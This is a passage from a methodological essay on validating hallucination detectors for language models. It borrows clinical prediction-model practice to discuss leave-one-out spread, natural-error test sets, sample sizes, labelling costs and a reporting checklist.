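The spread of the results can matter more than their average. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used 14 studies of patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Their model's AUROC averaged 0.74 in the left-out studies, close to the 0.77 from internal validation. But the results ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, and differences between the studies explained most of the variation. Researchers who validated the model on only one of these studies could have concluded that it was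 useless or that it was excellent, depending on the study. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of about 0.57 to 0.91 for the AUROC in a new study.

Tests of hallucination detectors have produced similar gaps between the average and the worst case. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) left out each of four question-answering benchmarks in turn and chose all settings without using the one left out. Over twelve combinations of language model and benchmark, one detector's AUROC was 0.036 lower on average, and 0.12 lower in the worst case, than after training on the benchmark itself.

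*FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) ran this kind of test on HaluBench's six sources. No method had an AUROC above 0.53 on FinanceBench. A detector called LLM-Check, fitted on DROP alone, averaged 0.56 over the six sources, but its scores ranged from 0.44 on RAGTruth to 0.81 on HaluEval. (Each source had only 138 to 166 test examples, so an AUROC near 0.5 could be off by 0.09 or more.)

Four of HaluBench's sources, FinanceBench, DROP, CovidQA and PubMedQA, share one GPT-4o prompt. If a developer left out only one of them, the detector could still train on the same procedure through the other three. The developer would have to leave out all four to test the detector on a new procedure.

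Developers can also leave some language models out of a detector's training data. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on one model's raw activations and tested them on another's, and AUROC was only 0.47 to 0.52. Detectors that used relations between the activations at different word pieces scored 0.62 to 0.67. Semantic entropy, which needs no training, scored about 0.75. In its main experiments, *CHORD* left out a whole family of models at a time, such as all the Llama models. This is stricter than leaving out a single model, because related models may behave similarly.

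Spread is worth reporting in ordinary benchmark tests too. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector to give a claim and its paraphrase the same verdict. Its average F1 over the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact was 79.7%, or 1.3 points above the best competing detector. Its scores on the individual datasets ranged from 61.5% to 89.5%, so the choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice between those two detectors. (Some of the range may reflect different error rates, which also affect F1.)

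*Untapped potential of multicenter studies* warns that validating a model by leaving out one centre at a time doesn't guarantee that it will perform well in settings missing from the data altogether. Likewise, if every procedure in a collection injects errors, leaving out each one in turn provides no direct evidence about how a detector handles natural errors.

### A test on natural errors

The strongest evidence comes from a test that resembles ordinary use. Its main features come from established clinical practice, with a language model's outputs in place of patients.

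The developer should take all consecutive outputs from a period of use, or a random sample of them, and keep the errors at their real rate. Choosing outputs that users complained about, or that another detector found suspicious, would change the error rate and the mix of cases. Riley and colleagues give a clinical example of the same problem. UK Biobank recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so validating a model on that data leaves its performance on younger and older people uncertain.

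Labellers should have the output and its source, but not the detector's score. A labeller who knew that the detector had flagged an output might search it harder for an error, which would make the detector look better than it is.

The developer should also fix the threshold beforehand, using other data. A good AUROC in a new setting doesn't guarantee that an old threshold still works there. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model on one held-out hospital at a time. AUROC was consistent across hospitals, but the gap between the average predicted risk and the actual complication rate varied, mainly because of one hospital with few patients. A hallucination detector could likewise rank texts equally well at two companies but, with the same threshold, raise far more false alarms at one.

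Researchers should report results separately for each task, language model and error type. Otherwise, a detector can raise its score by recognising the task or the model, as on RAGTruth. Separate results also let others work out how much of a later drop in performance comes from a different mix of errors.

### How many errors are enough?

*Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) recommends at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. For a hallucination detector, an event is a text that contains an error. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites similar rules of thumb of 100 events and 100 non-events for AUROC and calibration slope, and 200 of each for a calibration curve.

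They treat these numbers only as a starting point and prefer a calculation for each model. To show the danger of small samples, they simulated validations of a well-calibrated COVID-19 model with 100 patients each, about 43 of whom deteriorated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across samples.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, provide formulas for detectors that flag or pass each case. For sensitivity, the number of cases needed is

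N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error the researchers will accept. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1, which requires a standard error of at most 0.1/3.92, or about 0.026. If a developer expects a sensitivity of 0.8, the test needs about 246 errors. With 100 errors, the interval would run from about 0.72 to 0.88.

The number of texts to label depends on how common errors are. If a fifth of the texts contain one, finding 246 errors means labelling about 1,230 texts. Lin and colleagues found a rate of 1.7% in real peer reviews and had only 20 errors to test on. At that rate, finding 246 would mean labelling more than 14,000 texts.

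A published confidence interval can be narrow even when the test included too few errors. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.932 for one detector on a set of science questions, with a 95% interval of 0.883 to 0.976, but only 5 of the 200 answers contained an error. The interval was calculated by resampling the same data, which can't reveal kinds of error that weren't among those five. A sixth error that the detector ranked below every correct answer would have lowered the AUROC to 0.78, far below the interval.

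### Is this too expensive?

Testing a detector on rare natural errors can be very expensive. Zhang and colleagues paid crowd workers 20 cents per label, and at that rate labelling 14,000 outputs would cost about $2,800. Harder texts cost much more to label. Laban and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 minutes per summary for an earlier benchmark. At the $20 an hour they paid their own annotators, 14,000 such labels would cost $140,000.

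Edited texts are cheaper to label because an annotator who has read the document can quickly judge many small changes to one summary. SummEdits cost about $300 per domain, compared with an estimated $6,000 for labelling a similar number of summaries the older way. A developer can therefore start with a small crossed test and drop a detector that flags most truth-preserving edits before paying for a large natural test.

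Sampling can also reduce the labelling needed for the natural test. Suppose a detector flags 500 of 10,000 outputs. The developer has people label all 500, along with a random 1,000 of the 9,500 that the detector passed, mixed together so that labellers can't tell which were flagged. If they find 150 errors among the flagged outputs and 5 among the others, the positive predictive value is 150/500, or 30%. Scaling the 5 errors up to all 9,500 passed outputs gives about 48, so the estimated sensitivity is 150/198, or 0.76.

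This requires 1,500 labels instead of 10,000, but the sensitivity estimate is much less precise. It depends on only 5 missed errors, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.91. That may be enough to reject a poor detector, but not to choose between two good ones. A developer who can't collect more labels can still publish the result with its interval and make a narrower claim.

### Is local validation enough for one fixed system?

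A company that runs a single chatbot may argue that its detector only needs to work on that chatbot. Riley and colleagues would largely agree, since they want a validation to represent the setting where people will use the model, which can be the same setting where it was developed. A bank, for example, doesn't need to test its detector on summaries of Shakespeare. The bank can even benefit from a detector that relies on a shortcut, as long as the shortcut keeps predicting errors in its own chatbot's answers.

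But the bank needs natural errors from that chatbot. Even with its own documents, injecting errors and splitting the examples at random would give it only a shared-procedure test. It would also have to repeat the test on natural errors whenever it changed the language model, the prompt or the kind of document. A crossed test, or leaving out one procedure at a time, would help it judge how likely the detector is to keep working after such a change.

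A developer who sells the detector to other companies is making a broader claim and needs evidence from several systems.

### A reporting checklist

TRIPOD+AI already covers much of this for clinical models. The right-hand column separates established practice from proposals for hallucination detectors.

| What to report | Status |
|---|---|
| How the training and test data differ in source texts, generator model, prompt, error types, filters and labelling rule | Clinical researchers compare populations and measurements; comparing generation procedures is a proposal |
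| The score of an evidence-blind baseline on the same test | Established in research on natural language inference |
| The share of texts flagged in each of the four cells of a crossed test | Proposal |
| The score on each left-out procedure, with the average and the range | Established for hospitals and studies; a proposal for generation procedures |
| How the developer selected the natural outputs, their error rate, and what information the labellers had | Established in clinical research |
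| The threshold and the data used to choose it | Established in clinical research |
| The number of errors, with 95% intervals for sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value | Established in clinical research |
| Separate results for each task, language model and error type | Clinical researchers report subgroups; this choice of groups is a proposal |
| The strongest claim the evidence supports, with the systems and dates it covers | Proposal, based on the ranking of tests |
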